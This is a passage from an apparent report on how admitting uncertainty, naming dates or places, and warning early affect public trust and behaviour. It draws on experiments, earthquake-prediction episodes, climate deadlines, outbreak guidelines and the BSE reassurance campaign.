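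A third experiment, with 2,250 UK adults, included forecasts. A hedge about the current global temperature lowered trust in the number considerably (*d* = 0.78), while a hedge about the temperature in 2050 had no significant effect compared with the forecast alone. But a hedge about unemployment in 2025 lowered trust in both the number and its source. Kerr and colleagues suggest that people find blunt admissions of uncertainty more acceptable on subjects they already consider uncertain.

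Some evidence on ranges is less favourable. Kreps and Kriner (2020), whose work Kerr and colleagues discuss, found that Americans expressed less trust in scientists in general when a forecast of COVID-19 deaths gave a fairly wide range rather than a single number. Ranges probably don't reduce trust in most cases, but very wide ones on politically charged subjects may.

### Admitting that the evidence is poor

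Forecasters of unprecedented events often have little evidence on which to base an estimate, which is a more basic problem than imprecision. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, tested the effects of admitting this kind of uncertainty in three experiments with 6,489 UK residents. In the first, in April 2020, all participants read that an estimated 8 in 100 people who tested positive for COVID-19 in the UK would die. Some also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain, either because experts disagreed or because data were lacking.

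Both statements lowered trust in the figure by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation and made people less willing to base decisions on it. The effects of the two reasons did not differ significantly. This is slightly surprising, because reviews of earlier research had found that people react worst to uncertainty caused by disagreement among experts.

The later experiments added a statement that the evidence was of high quality. This made no significant difference to trust compared with saying nothing about quality, but saying that the quality was low or unknown reduced trust. People apparently assume that published figures rest on decent evidence unless told otherwise, so forecasters lose trust by admitting that their evidence is weak and gain little by saying that it is strong.

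The most obvious explanation for why a range reduces trust less than an admission of poor evidence is that a range limits how wrong the figure can be. Readers can still use a figure given as "8 in 100, range 6 to 10", but if they read "8 in 100, but the evidence is uncertain", they can't tell whether the truth is 7 or 1, so it is sensible to give the figure less weight. A verbal hedge also leaves the size of the possible error unclear, and it had about the same effect on trust in COVID-19 figures in the UK as an admission of poor evidence. In the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, people also trusted a number less the more uncertain they thought it was, and hedges made numbers seem about twice as uncertain as ranges did.

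A range may also suggest that the forecaster has the uncertainty under control. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, cite interview research in which this impression reassured people. A third explanation is that the studies measured different things. Schneider and colleagues asked whether the figure was accurate, reliable and trustworthy, not whether the scientists were. Their participants may have trusted the figure less without thinking less of the scientists who were frank about its uncertainty.

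If these explanations are right, a forecaster with hardly any evidence could keep the public's trust by presenting a guess as a range. Kerr and colleagues took their ranges from existing research reports, whereas a range for a catastrophe that has never happened rests largely on personal judgement. An honest forecaster would have to give the range and also admit that the outcome could fall outside it, or that some of the danger can't be measured. An experiment on sea level comes closest to testing this combination.

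### Sea level, with and without the storms

In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) gave a national sample of Americans scientists' predictions of how much global warming would raise sea levels. Some people read only the most likely estimate. Others also read the worst case, or both the best and the worst case ("as little as 1 foot, or as much as 4 feet"). Adding both ends of the range increased trust in the scientists and acceptance of their message, but adding only the worst case did not.

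Half the participants then read a further admission that other forces made the full extent of future damage impossible to measure, and that storm surge could worsen the effects of sea-level rise unpredictably (Stanford University, 2019). This admission removed the benefit of the range, according to the copy of the university's release on PreventionWeb. The results held regardless of education and party affiliation.

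Kerr and colleagues never found that giving a range increased trust, but they cite other research on climate and earthquakes in which stating uncertainty did. In one study, Nakayachi and colleagues (2018) gave people estimates of earthquake risk, with or without a statement that the assessment was highly uncertain. The statement increased trust in seismologists when the probability was 20%, but not when it was 70% or 100%. Readers may find a single confident number about the distant future implausible, and so trust a forecaster more for admitting uncertainty.

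The worst-case result matters for people who warn of catastrophes because the worst case is often what they most want to communicate. Sandman's advice to describe it vividly, without implying that it is likely, may still be right, but the sea-level experiment suggests that forecasters should describe the best case too.

The storm-surge result is harder to act on. *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, a post about the experiment, recommends that scientists weigh the pros and cons of disclosing each kind of uncertainty. Participants rated their trust before any storm had arrived. A forecaster who followed those ratings alone would give the range and leave out the storms, and if a storm later flooded a town beyond the 4-foot line, residents might well ask why nobody had mentioned the possibility.

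### Worry about the unknown

Stated uncertainty can also affect how frightened people are. People tend to react badly when the probabilities themselves are unknown, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. In the classic demonstration, people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture, although they have no reason to think the second urn has worse odds. With health threats, ambiguity can make people see more risk, worry more and avoid decisions.

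One theory is that people dislike ambiguity because it makes them feel ignorant compared with somebody who knows more. If so, telling them that nobody knows should make them dislike it less. *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty About the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Han, 2021) describes a test of this idea with 1,497 US adults in May and June 2020. A control group read basic information about the disease. The other four groups also read about how much scientists did not know, and three of these each received a different additional message, which presented the uncertainty as normal and unavoidable, expressed hope about future advances, or encouraged concern for the community.

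People who read about the uncertainty thought they were more likely to catch COVID-19, and worried more about it, than the control group did. Those who also read that uncertainty was normal did not differ significantly from the control group on either measure, while those who read the messages about hope and community worried more than the control group, by 0.27 and 0.20 standard deviations. This is weak evidence that the normalising message works, because the group that read it did not differ significantly from the group that read about the uncertainty alone, and a similar message had failed in an earlier experiment about an imaginary pandemic.

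The extra worry did not change people's willingness to wash their hands, wear masks and take other precautions, and those who read about the uncertainty were slightly more willing to get vaccinated (*d* = 0.17). For someone warning of a serious danger, a little more worry may be acceptable if people remain as willing to act. But Han and his co-authors did not ask whether participants trusted the scientists.

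These averages may hide opposite reactions. Adams, Ratcliff and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating scientific uncertainty in the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, gave 1,186 US adults messages about social distancing that varied in certainty, just after WHO declared the pandemic. Among people with more than a high school education, uncertain messages were associated with stronger intentions to keep their distance, apparently because these people thought harder about the subject. Among people with less education, the same messages seemed less credible and were associated with weaker intentions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports a similar split in earlier studies of environmental risks, in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A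 forecaster who gives a range should therefore expect some people to trust them less for it, even if average trust doesn't change.

Wegwarth, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of German Public Attitudes Toward Health Communications*, instead asked people in Germany which they preferred among COVID-19 messages that expressed different degrees of uncertainty. Han and his co-authors cite the study to support the view that candour can increase trust when people already expect uncertainty. Preferences are only indirect evidence, because people may ask for candour and still think less of the official who provides it. Wegwarth and colleagues were also concerned about what happens when events later contradict an official who sounded certain, which experiments that measure trust only once can't show.

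### Candour first, bad news later

Stedtnitz and colleagues designed a two-stage experiment to test whether stating uncertainty protects trust in a forecast when bad news follows. On 22 December 2020, they asked 2,165 UK residents to imagine being offered a COVID-19 vaccine. A control group of about a quarter received no statistics. The rest read the manufacturer's figures on either the vaccine's effectiveness or its side effects. One group saw a single estimate, a second also saw a range, and a third saw the range with an explanation of why the figures could not be more exact.

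After answering some questions about themselves, participants read that the vaccine had been in use for a few months and that the manufacturer had updated its results. The new figure was at the worst end of the range.

| | Effectiveness | Serious side effects |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 90% | 2 in 10,000 people |
| Range, shown to some | 83% to 97% | 1 to 6 in 10,000 people |
| Later result, shown to all three groups | 83% | 6 in 10,000 people |

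At the first stage, giving a range did not reduce willingness to take the vaccine, and it did worse than the single estimate in only one of eight comparisons. In that one, people who saw the range of side effects with the explanation rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale. The explanation mentioned that side effects might appear later, which may have given people something new to worry about.

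The bad news then made people somewhat less willing to take the vaccine. Among those who read about effectiveness, people who had seen a range remained more willing than people who had seen only "90%". Among those who read about side effects, the difference was similar but not quite statistically significant. Seeing a range had little benefit for people's ratings of how safe or effective the vaccine was.

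Stedtnitz and colleagues thought that the range would work by making the later figure less surprising, so they asked people how the update compared with what they had expected. Among those who had seen only the 90% estimate, 11% said that the vaccine was about as effective as expected, compared with 30% of those who had seen the range (a difference of 19 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 26). But most people seem to remember the central estimate as a promise, since 61% of those who saw the range still said that the vaccine was less effective than they had expected, even though the later figure, 83%, was one of the two numbers in the range.

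*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that measured trust in a speaker among 328 UK adults in November 2020. Participants imagined a government representative announcing a vaccine on the news. In one version, the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective and would significantly reduce infections. In the other, the representative said that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. All participants then imagined finding reliable research a week later that put the figure nearer 40%.

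Both groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement. After the conflicting research, trust fell in both groups, but further among people who had heard the confident version, leaving a gap of 0.34 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.55). Stating the uncertainty apparently had a larger effect on trust in the representative than on willingness to get vaccinated, where the final difference was smaller (*d* = 0.20) and not quite statistically significant.

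The candid representative was also wrong, since 40% was outside the stated range, but still lost less trust. People may have taken the admission of uncertainty as a sign of honesty, or it may have led them to expect the figure to change. We can't tell which part of the announcement helped, because the candid version differed from the confident one in its range, explanation and tone. Stedtnitz and colleagues isolated the effect of the range but did not measure trust in the source, so neither experiment shows that a range alone protects a forecaster's reputation.

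### From vaccines to catastrophes

These are the closest tests of whether early candour protects trust later, but they differ considerably from a warning about a large, uncertain harm. The first gap is that neither team asked participants whether they were angry. Batteux and colleagues asked how excited, confident, worried and uncertain they felt, and Stedtnitz and colleagues asked about expectations and intentions. A disappointing vaccine figure may make people trust a representative a little less without upsetting them much, but someone who has lost a relative may look for someone to blame. We don't know whether a range published years earlier would calm that person or look like an excuse prepared in advance.

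The stakes were also low. The vaccine turned out to be 83% effective instead of 90%, or 40% instead of 60%, and nobody in the experiments was harmed. Participants could still remember the range when the bad news came. In a real case, newspapers might repeat only the central figure, and the forecaster's opponents would have a strong incentive to ignore the caveats.

A survey of vaccine-hesitant people gives some idea of reactions outside the laboratory. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that 265 of 763 participants had become more sceptical of vaccines in general in response to what scientists and politicians said. Most of them found the communication incomprehensible, and the reason they most often ranked first was a gap between official claims and the pandemic as they saw it. That fits the idea that overconfident claims reduce trust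 later. But these people were hesitant about vaccines and were explaining their change of mind afterwards, so the survey can't show that more candour would have kept their trust.

Batteux and colleagues also cite two studies of situations closer to a failed warning. Dieckmann and colleagues (2010) told people that a terrorist attack had taken place and showed them the earlier intelligence forecasts. Participants considered forecasters who had expressed uncertainty more credible and less deserving of blame. This result is encouraging because blame is close to anger, and an attack is closer to a catastrophe than a weak vaccine is. Jenkins and colleagues (2019) studied geological events that occurred after forecasters had called them unlikely. They found no evidence that forecasters who had expressed uncertainty kept more credibility than those who had not.

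Many warnings also differ from vaccine estimates in a way that more realism wouldn't fix. A vaccine's effectiveness is a quantity, so a later measurement can fall inside or outside the estimated range. But if the observatory gives Mount Hessel a 10% to 35% chance of erupting by 2035, the volcano will either erupt or not, and neither outcome falls inside that range. The range could still soften the reaction if the observatory later raised its estimate from 20% to 30%, but it may do much less if the volcano is still quiet in 2036.

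## What naming a date or a place does

Naming a date or a place gives people something to plan around and makes a harm easier to picture, but each added detail also makes the forecast less likely to be exactly right. If nothing had happened by 2036, the observatory would be embarrassed only because it had named 2035. Past earthquake warnings show that a named date can hold a region's attention even when nearly all experts reject the forecast. Where researchers measured how people responded, most had taken only quick, cheap steps.

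### Detail makes a forecast more believable and less likely

Mudflows burying houses in Port Arden in 2031 must be less likely than Mount Hessel causing trouble of some kind at some time, because they are only one way it could do so. People often judge the more specific event to be more likely. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning*, called this error the conjunction fallacy and showed that it affects forecasts.

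In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 Canadian students to estimate the probability of events in the following year. Half of the students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. Their average was higher, at 3.1%, even though a flood in California is also a flood in North America. At a forecasting congress that July, a group made up mostly of professional analysts put the chance of a complete break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a break at 0.47%.

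Tversky and Kahneman argue that the added detail supplies a cause, and that people judge how well the cause would produce the outcome instead of how likely both are together. In a related test, 58% of students thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a different man, so it could not explain the heart attack, 29% made the equivalent error.

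These results bear more directly on naming a mechanism than on naming a date, because a date alone doesn't explain how an event could happen. The flood question changed the place and the cause together, so we can't tell how much the word "California" contributed. The detail may also have reminded people of a danger they had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimates were too low. According to Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. But when Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey fitted each description, 65% still gave the combination the higher figure.

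### The arithmetic of a named year

Suppose the observatory is right that Mount Hessel has a 10% chance of erupting in the ten years from 2026 to 2035, and that the risk is the same every year. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is then 0.9, so the chance of an eruption in any one year is

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or about 1.05%.

A forecaster who predicts an eruption in a particular year will be wrong roughly 99 times in 100, even though the ten-year figure is sound. Even if the volcano erupts during the decade, the named year will be wrong about nine times in ten. The table narrows the claim further, to one town, assuming that a mudflow would hit only one of five equally exposed towns.

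| Claim | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| Mount Hessel will erupt between 2026 and 2035 | 10% |
| It will erupt in 2031 | About 1% |
| It will erupt in June 2031 | About 0.09% |
| It will erupt in June 2031 and the mudflow will hit Port Arden | About 0.02% |

The observatory could avoid the error by giving 2031 a 1% chance, but residents would then have little reason to act that year. The chance over a ten-year window is large enough to take seriously, but people can put off preparing until later in the decade. Naming a specific year has less of a downside if the forecaster has evidence about timing, such as ash and steam coming out of the mountain.

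Seismologists often know how frequently a fault breaks but not when it will break next, which makes earthquakes a good test of what naming a date does. The four warnings below gave very different time windows, and the predicted earthquake did not happen within any of them.

| Place | Who gave the warning | Window | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, Peru | A US government geophysicist | Particular days in 1981, revised several times | No clear figure |
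| New Madrid, Missouri | A business consultant | 1–5 December 1990 | 50% |
| Parkfield, California | The US Geological Survey (USGS) | 1985–1993 | More than 90% |
| Nankai Trough, Japan | The Japan Meteorological Agency | About a week from 8 August 2024 | "Relatively higher" than usual |

### Lima, 1981

Brian Brady of the US Bureau of Mines studied rock bursts, which are sudden and often violent fractures in deep mines. He believed that the cracking that precedes a rock burst also precedes an earthquake, on a vastly larger scale. In October 1974 a magnitude 8.1 earthquake southwest of Lima killed 78 people, and its aftershocks died down abruptly the next month. Brady concluded that a much bigger earthquake was coming. *A Seismological Retrospective of the Brady-Spence Prediction* (Hough, 2010) describes what happened next.

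In 1977 Brady predicted a magnitude 8.4 earthquake for late 1980. The following June he revised this to a magnitude of about 9.2, comparable to the Chilean earthquake of 1960, in October or November 1981. By April 1981 he expected a first great shock on 28 June and a larger one later. William Spence, a USGS geophysicist, supported him, and the forecast became known as the Brady–Spence prediction.

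Other USGS scientists were unconvinced and pointed out in 1979 that Brady had published no full account of his theory. But Paul Krumpe, a science adviser at the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, found it compelling and promoted it within the government for two years. USGS leaders hesitated to attack the prediction in public, partly because nobody wanted to promise that Peru would have no large earthquake in the next few years.

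Ordinary Peruvians began to hear of the prediction in late 1979. In February 1980 the head of the country's Red Cross asked the US for help with preparations, and journalists who learned of his list of requested supplies focused on one item, 100,000 body bags. Inquiries overwhelmed the civil defence agency. Many people also blamed the prediction for a significant fall in foreign tourism, though Hough cites no estimate of how much of the fall it caused.

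In January 1981 the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, a US expert panel, spent two days questioning Brady. He spoke of "cosmological horizons" and Einstein's field equations, and the members told him they could not follow. They concluded that neither his data nor his theory supported the predicted times, places and magnitudes. One Denver newspaper presented the council's confusion almost as evidence of Brady's brilliance. The council also had to concede that it could not rule out a major earthquake on any given day.

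This verdict did little to calm people in Lima. John Filson, a USGS official, arrived on 25 June at the embassy's request to reassure people, and was astonished by their anxiety. Every newspaper had a front-page story about Brady, and property values had fallen sharply. Many people who could afford it left town for the weekend, and staff at Filson's hotel said bookings were about a third of normal. By then Spence had withdrawn his support because an expected foreshock had not come. Brady had moved the date to 10 July, but the news apparently had not reached Peru.

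Nothing happened on 28 June, and one newspaper filled its front page with those words. Peruvian officials, who had been ambivalent, now rejected the prediction, and Brady formally withdrew it in July. The uneventful Sunday largely ended the fear, which two days of expert testimony had failed to do. A named date lets people who know no seismology see that a forecast has failed. This works only if the forecaster keeps to the date. Brady had changed his at least three times since May, and Filson worried that if he kept doing so he would eventually be right by luck.

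Filson's impressions come from four days in the capital at the height of the scare. In *Socioeconomic reverberations of earthquake prediction*, Olson and Olson (2001) studied the whole period from 1979 to 1981 and found widespread anxiety but relatively little change in behaviour. Companies reviewed their emergency plans, and insurance cover rose significantly but temporarily across the country. The two accounts are compatible, since a few cautious buyers and travellers can hurt hotels and house sellers while most residents stay where they are.

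### New Madrid, 1990

Iben Browning had a doctorate in zoology and sold a newsletter on climate and business. He gave a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 near New Madrid, Missouri, within two days of 2–3 December 1990, because he thought unusually strong tidal forces would trigger it. He gave roughly similar odds for earthquakes near Tokyo and in California. Like Brady, he gave a cause as well as a date. Tversky and Kahneman's results suggest that naming a cause would have made the forecast more convincing.

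Nearly all seismologists rejected Browning's prediction. One exception was David Stewart, who ran an earthquake centre at Southeast Missouri State University. His praise appeared in advertisements for a $99 video of Browning. St. Louis Public Radio (2008) attributes much of the public's fascination to the precise dates. Newspapers quoted the experts' objections, but each headline prompted a public reaction that became the subject of another headline, according to Indiana University's *How the media covered the “earthquake”*.

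*Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993) collects evidence of what people did. Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million adding earthquake cover to their policies. A Red Cross chapter near St. Louis handed out almost all of its 230,000 preparedness guides. On 3 December, school closures kept up to 40,000 Missouri pupils at home, and about 30 television and radio vans waited in New Madrid. No earthquake of magnitude 6 or more occurred anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December.

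Insurance applications show the date's influence most clearly. State Farm received about 2,000 applications a day from Missouri before 3 December and about 50 a day afterwards. Browning had given homeowners a deadline, which most earthquake forecasts lack. The deadline was false, because the fault was just as dangerous in January, but homeowners who bought policies because of it were still insured.

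These counts don't show what share of households prepared, and the accounts of fear are even less reliable. Spence, Herrmann and colleagues report anxiety, panic and hysteria among callers to earthquake centres, but calm people had little reason to phone. Practical advice may have helped those who were frightened. The director of New Madrid's museum told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that visitors had been "just hysterical" in September and calmed down after officials began holding preparedness seminars.

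### Parkfield, 1985 to 1993

The USGS had better grounds for naming a date at Parkfield, a small settlement on the San Andreas fault. Moderate earthquakes had occurred there roughly every 22 years, most recently in 1966. In April 1985 the agency announced that another, of magnitude 5.5 to 6, was more than 90% likely by 1993, and that it could reach magnitude 7. California's emergency office then mailed more than 122,000 households a brochure that explained the prediction and listed about 20 ways to prepare for an earthquake and six ways to limit the damage.

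Mileti, Fitzpatrick and Farhar (1990), in *Risk Communication and Public Response to the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, surveyed residents of three towns by post.

| | Coalinga | Paso Robles | Taft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the predicted epicentre | 25 miles | 25 miles | 75 miles |
| Recent damaging earthquake | Yes | No | No |
| Had heard of the prediction | 94% | 86% | 65% |
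| Thought their household inadequately prepared | 63% | 78% | 81% |
| Saw good effects of the prediction | 56% | 62% | 71% |
| Saw bad effects of the prediction | 43% | 29% | 27% |

About three-quarters of respondents in each town looked for more information, and about half prepared in some way. They favoured quick measures. Between 13% and 23% rearranged household items to make them safer, 10% to 20% bought earthquake insurance, and 7% to 17% bolted the house to its foundation. These figures are fairly high for a threat that might be years away, but people who returned a questionnaire about earthquakes may also have been more inclined to prepare for one.

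The prediction seems to have made the danger feel closer, since respondents expected more harm in the period up to 1993 than in any later period. But each detail of the prediction, such as its magnitude or probability, was accurately recalled by fewer than half the respondents in every town. Mileti and Fitzpatrick suggest in a later chapter that people may have sorted the risk into two categories instead of weighing its probability. If so, the public might treat a 70% forecast and a 90% forecast the same way.

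People who remembered the predicted magnitude and damage, and specific advice such as strapping down the water heater, were also more likely to have acted. Mileti and colleagues take this as support for specific warnings. It could equally mean that people who were already interested in earthquakes both read the brochure more carefully and prepared more. In *The Causal Sequence of Risk Communication in the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Mileti and Fitzpatrick (1992) describe how people first hear a message repeatedly or see others respond to it, then look for information themselves, and then decide what to do, so the brochure probably worked as one message among several.

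Coalinga's residents complained the most about the prediction's effects, such as those on the local economy, and also did the most to prepare. Evidently, a warning can be both resented and followed in the same town. But Coalinga had recently suffered a damaging earthquake, which could explain both the complaints and the preparation.

Naming a place may also have led people elsewhere to pay less attention. Taft was inside the area at risk from a magnitude 7 earthquake, but its residents took less notice than people in the other two towns. Mileti and colleagues suspect that the name "Parkfield" made Taft's residents think the danger was to another town, and they advise against naming predictions after towns. Taft was also three times as far away as the other two towns, so its residents may have reacted mainly to the distance.

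The earthquake came in 2004, according to EARTH Magazine's *Earthquake prediction*. That was more than a decade after the several-year window the USGS had named, even though the agency had based the window on a regular record of past earthquakes and stated a probability.

### A week in August 2024

Japan now uses rules fixed in advance to issue earthquake warnings for limited periods for the Nankai Trough, an undersea fault zone off its Pacific coast. A Cabinet Office leaflet sets out which events in or around the zone lead to a public notice, including any earthquake of magnitude 7 or more. Officials therefore don't have to back anyone's theory about a date, and critics can check whether they followed the rules.

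A magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Miyazaki on 8 August 2024 led to the first megaquake advisory under this system, which covered 707 municipalities. In a notice, Ehime Prefecture told residents that the risk of a major earthquake was "relatively higher than usual", but that nobody could predict when one would strike and the situation might end without anything happening. It told them to make emergency preparations in case one struck. The agency ended the advisory on 15 August.

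The notice gave no probability for the megaquake. The meteorological agency did say, in a statement reproduced in slides hosted by Waseda University, that 10% to 20% of past large earthquakes had been followed by another of similar size. That figure was for a second earthquake about the size of the one off Miyazaki, far smaller than the feared megaquake.

The megaquake risk was probably small. When the advisory ended, the governor of Hyogo Prefecture reminded residents that a Nankai earthquake of magnitude 8 to 9 had a 70–80% chance of occurring within 30 years. If that risk is constant over time, it is roughly 1 in 1,000 for an ordinary week. Even if the Miyazaki earthquake had multiplied the risk by five, the chance of a megaquake that week would have been only about 1 in 200.

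University of Tokyo researchers surveyed people online from 9 to 11 August. Jiji Press (2024), in *20 Pct Take No Action over Nankai Trough Quake Warning*, reports answers from 5,600 people in the prefectures considered at risk. Of these, 83.0% had seen or heard the advisory. Asked what they did next, 21.0% said they had done nothing in particular. Apart from following the news, the most common response was checking supplies such as food and water (19.7%). Another 9.2% checked how they would contact their family, 8.1% checked that furniture would not topple, and 2.1% changed travel plans. The travel figure may understate the effect on hotels, since many respondents presumably had no trip to cancel.

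Naming the areas at risk made little difference to whether people knew of the advisory. In slides on the same survey, Yasumoto reports that 83.1% of people in the officially designated areas knew of it, compared with 79.9% elsewhere. In *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information*, Ohtani and Hayashi report an internet survey that found that 25% of people took no action and that the advisory had little effect on preparedness.

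Naoya Sekiya, a professor at the University of Tokyo centre that ran the first survey, considers this a failure of communication. He told Jiji Press that the message was ambiguous, and that people may have responded more to the assurance that they could carry on with daily life than to the call for caution. But modest action was also a sensible response if the chance was about 1 in 200, which made it worth checking the water supply but not leaving town. Neither the surveys nor the governor's thanks for residents' "calm and composed actions" can show whether people reasoned this way or simply weren't paying much attention.

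### Twelve years to save the climate

A climate deadline usually names the last date for action, not the date of a disaster. Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, trace the best-known one to a report on 1.5 °C of warming that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published in 2018. In the report's scenarios that keep warming to about that level, carbon dioxide emissions fall by roughly 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Campaigners turned the 2030 milestone, then 12 years away, into a warning that the world had 12 years left to avoid disastrous climate change.

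Listeners could take the twelve-year deadline to mean that disaster would strike in 2030, or that it would be too late to do anything afterwards. Both readings are misleading, because the damage grows with each fraction of a degree and emission cuts remain useful after a target is missed. Wagner and Samaras call the deadline both entirely wrong and "oh so right", and note that twelve years means something to any parent watching a child grow up.

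In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) argue that the IPCC should take responsibility for how its report is used and openly challenge the credibility of a fixed deadline. An earlier deadline illustrates one danger. In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising or stayed level after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* revisited the essay in 2020. When such a deadline is missed, whoever set it can declare the goal lost, which may discourage people, or set a new date, which may look like Brady's changes of schedule.

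Researchers can have good reasons for moving a climate deadline. A study described in a University of Oxford release calculated the latest year in which the world could start cutting emissions strongly and still meet a temperature target. That year depends on how fast emissions can fall once cuts begin. On the study's assumptions, the deadline for 1.5 °C had already passed unless governments took radical action. A scientist who assumes faster cuts will get a later date, but a newspaper reader who sees only the two dates may conclude that scientists keep changing their minds.

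The blog HotWhopper (2019) defends deadlines by arguing that large emission cuts need planning, which vague calls to act soon don't encourage. The blogger would rather be mocked when the world doesn't end than blamed for letting it end, and holds governments responsible for missed deadlines. The post also cites research favouring near deadlines over distant ones. The insurance applications in Missouri fit the idea that a date prompts action, but a homeowner can buy a policy alone in an afternoon, while meeting a climate deadline depends on decisions by governments and companies that the listener can influence only slightly.

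This dispute rests on argument more than on experiments. To settle it, researchers would have to give randomly chosen people the same climate warning with a near deadline, a distant one or none, and then question them again after the near deadline had passed. Menon and Zhang's experiment took only the first step, using arrival dates for AI instead of climate deadlines.

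## Telling people early compared with reassuring them

An official who learns of an uncertain danger can warn people early or reassure them. Official guidelines on epidemics recommend speaking early and advise against telling people not to worry. They rest mostly on professional experience and on cases that ended badly after officials said a risk was small or under control and turned out to be wrong. Experiments support parts of this advice. People usually think better of an organisation that discloses its own bad news, and vague reassurance doesn't seem to win more cooperation than candour. Whether early warning is better overall is much less certain, because people forget reassurances that turn out to be right.

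### What the official guidelines claim

WHO began work on its outbreak communication guidelines in early 2004, the year after the SARS epidemic. Its staff reviewed the research on risk communication, reduced it to a few features associated with success or failure, and asked outbreak experts from a range of countries and political systems to assess them. Canada and Singapore, which both had SARS outbreaks, helped fund the work.

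The guidelines give several reasons for announcing an outbreak early. Officials can hardly keep an outbreak secret, so somebody else will reveal it if they don't. People are likely to overestimate a risk that officials have hidden, and the news seems more frightening the longer officials have held it back, especially if an outsider breaks it. The small size of an outbreak or a lack of information is not reason enough to wait, and even one case of Ebola can justify an announcement. The guidelines acknowledge that early information is often incomplete and sometimes wrong, and that a quick announcement may surprise partners who disagree with it, but they conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks.

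WHO's *Outbreak communication* (2005), a longer companion report, states the aim of producing guidance that was "evidence-based" and "field-tested". But the guidelines cite none of the "abundant research" they refer to, and a panel's approval of a list is not a field test, which would compare outbreaks that officials announced early with similar ones they announced late. The companion report also acknowledges that strategies for using the mass media in outbreaks were less developed than WHO's work on local beliefs about disease.

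The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives similar advice in its manual, *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication*, whose first three principles are to be first, be right and be credible. The first two can conflict, because an official who waits until the facts are certain will seldom be first. According to *The Risk Communicator*, a CDC newsletter, a working group on later WHO guidance wanted it to be simple and easy to translate, so that countries with very different resources could use it. Simple rules are useful to a health ministry that has to act quickly, but they leave out the conditions under which the advice might fail.

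Sandman and Lanard make a more detailed case against over-reassurance. Lanard told Quartz early in the COVID-19 pandemic that officials should try to make the public as afraid, or as unafraid, as the officials are themselves. She considers this simple in theory but very hard for officials who are afraid of the public's fear. Like Sandman, she would rather people went through some of the upset before shocks such as the first death or the first critically ill child. Telling people to choose "facts, not fear" treats their emotions as a nuisance and may frighten them more.

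Researchers have tested some of these claims better than others.

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Panic is rare | Well supported by disaster research |
| Panic is rarest when officials have been candid | Plausible, but it needs a comparison of candid and evasive officials in similar emergencies |
| Bad news does more damage when an outsider reveals it | Supported by experiments on companies, which mostly measured trust and attitudes instead of fear |
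| Admitting that early information may change limits the damage if it does | Partly supported by the vaccine experiments of Batteux, Stedtnitz and their colleagues |
| The benefits of early warning outweigh the risks | A judgement, which depends on how often the harm arrives and what false alarms cost |

### British beef, 1986 to 1996

BSE, or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that British vets first identified in cattle in 1986. In 1989 a committee of scientists chaired by Sir Richard Southwood thought it most unlikely that BSE would affect human health, but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Lord Phillips's official inquiry, which reported in 2000, found that people later cited this provisional opinion as if it were established science.

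In 1990, vets found a disease similar to BSE in a domestic cat. According to a BBC report on the inquiry, this led the scientists to take the threat to humans much more seriously, but officials never told the public. That same year the agriculture minister, John Gummer, fed his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of journalists. Whenever the public became concerned, officials repeated that beef was safe to eat and that there was no evidence BSE could infect humans.

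The second statement doesn't follow from the first, because a disease that takes years to produce symptoms will leave no evidence of human infection for years, even if people are catching it. In March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the House of Commons that scientists had identified a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal human brain disease. Eating infected beef had probably caused the new form.

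The inquiry found that ministers and officials believed the risk to humans was remote and so were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. It did not find that the government had lied, but it called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and said that the public felt betrayed in 1996. It also found that the belief in a remote risk had made people less rigorous in carrying out measures to protect human health. Officials who keep telling the public that beef is safe may struggle to persuade slaughterhouses to remove every scrap of spinal cord.

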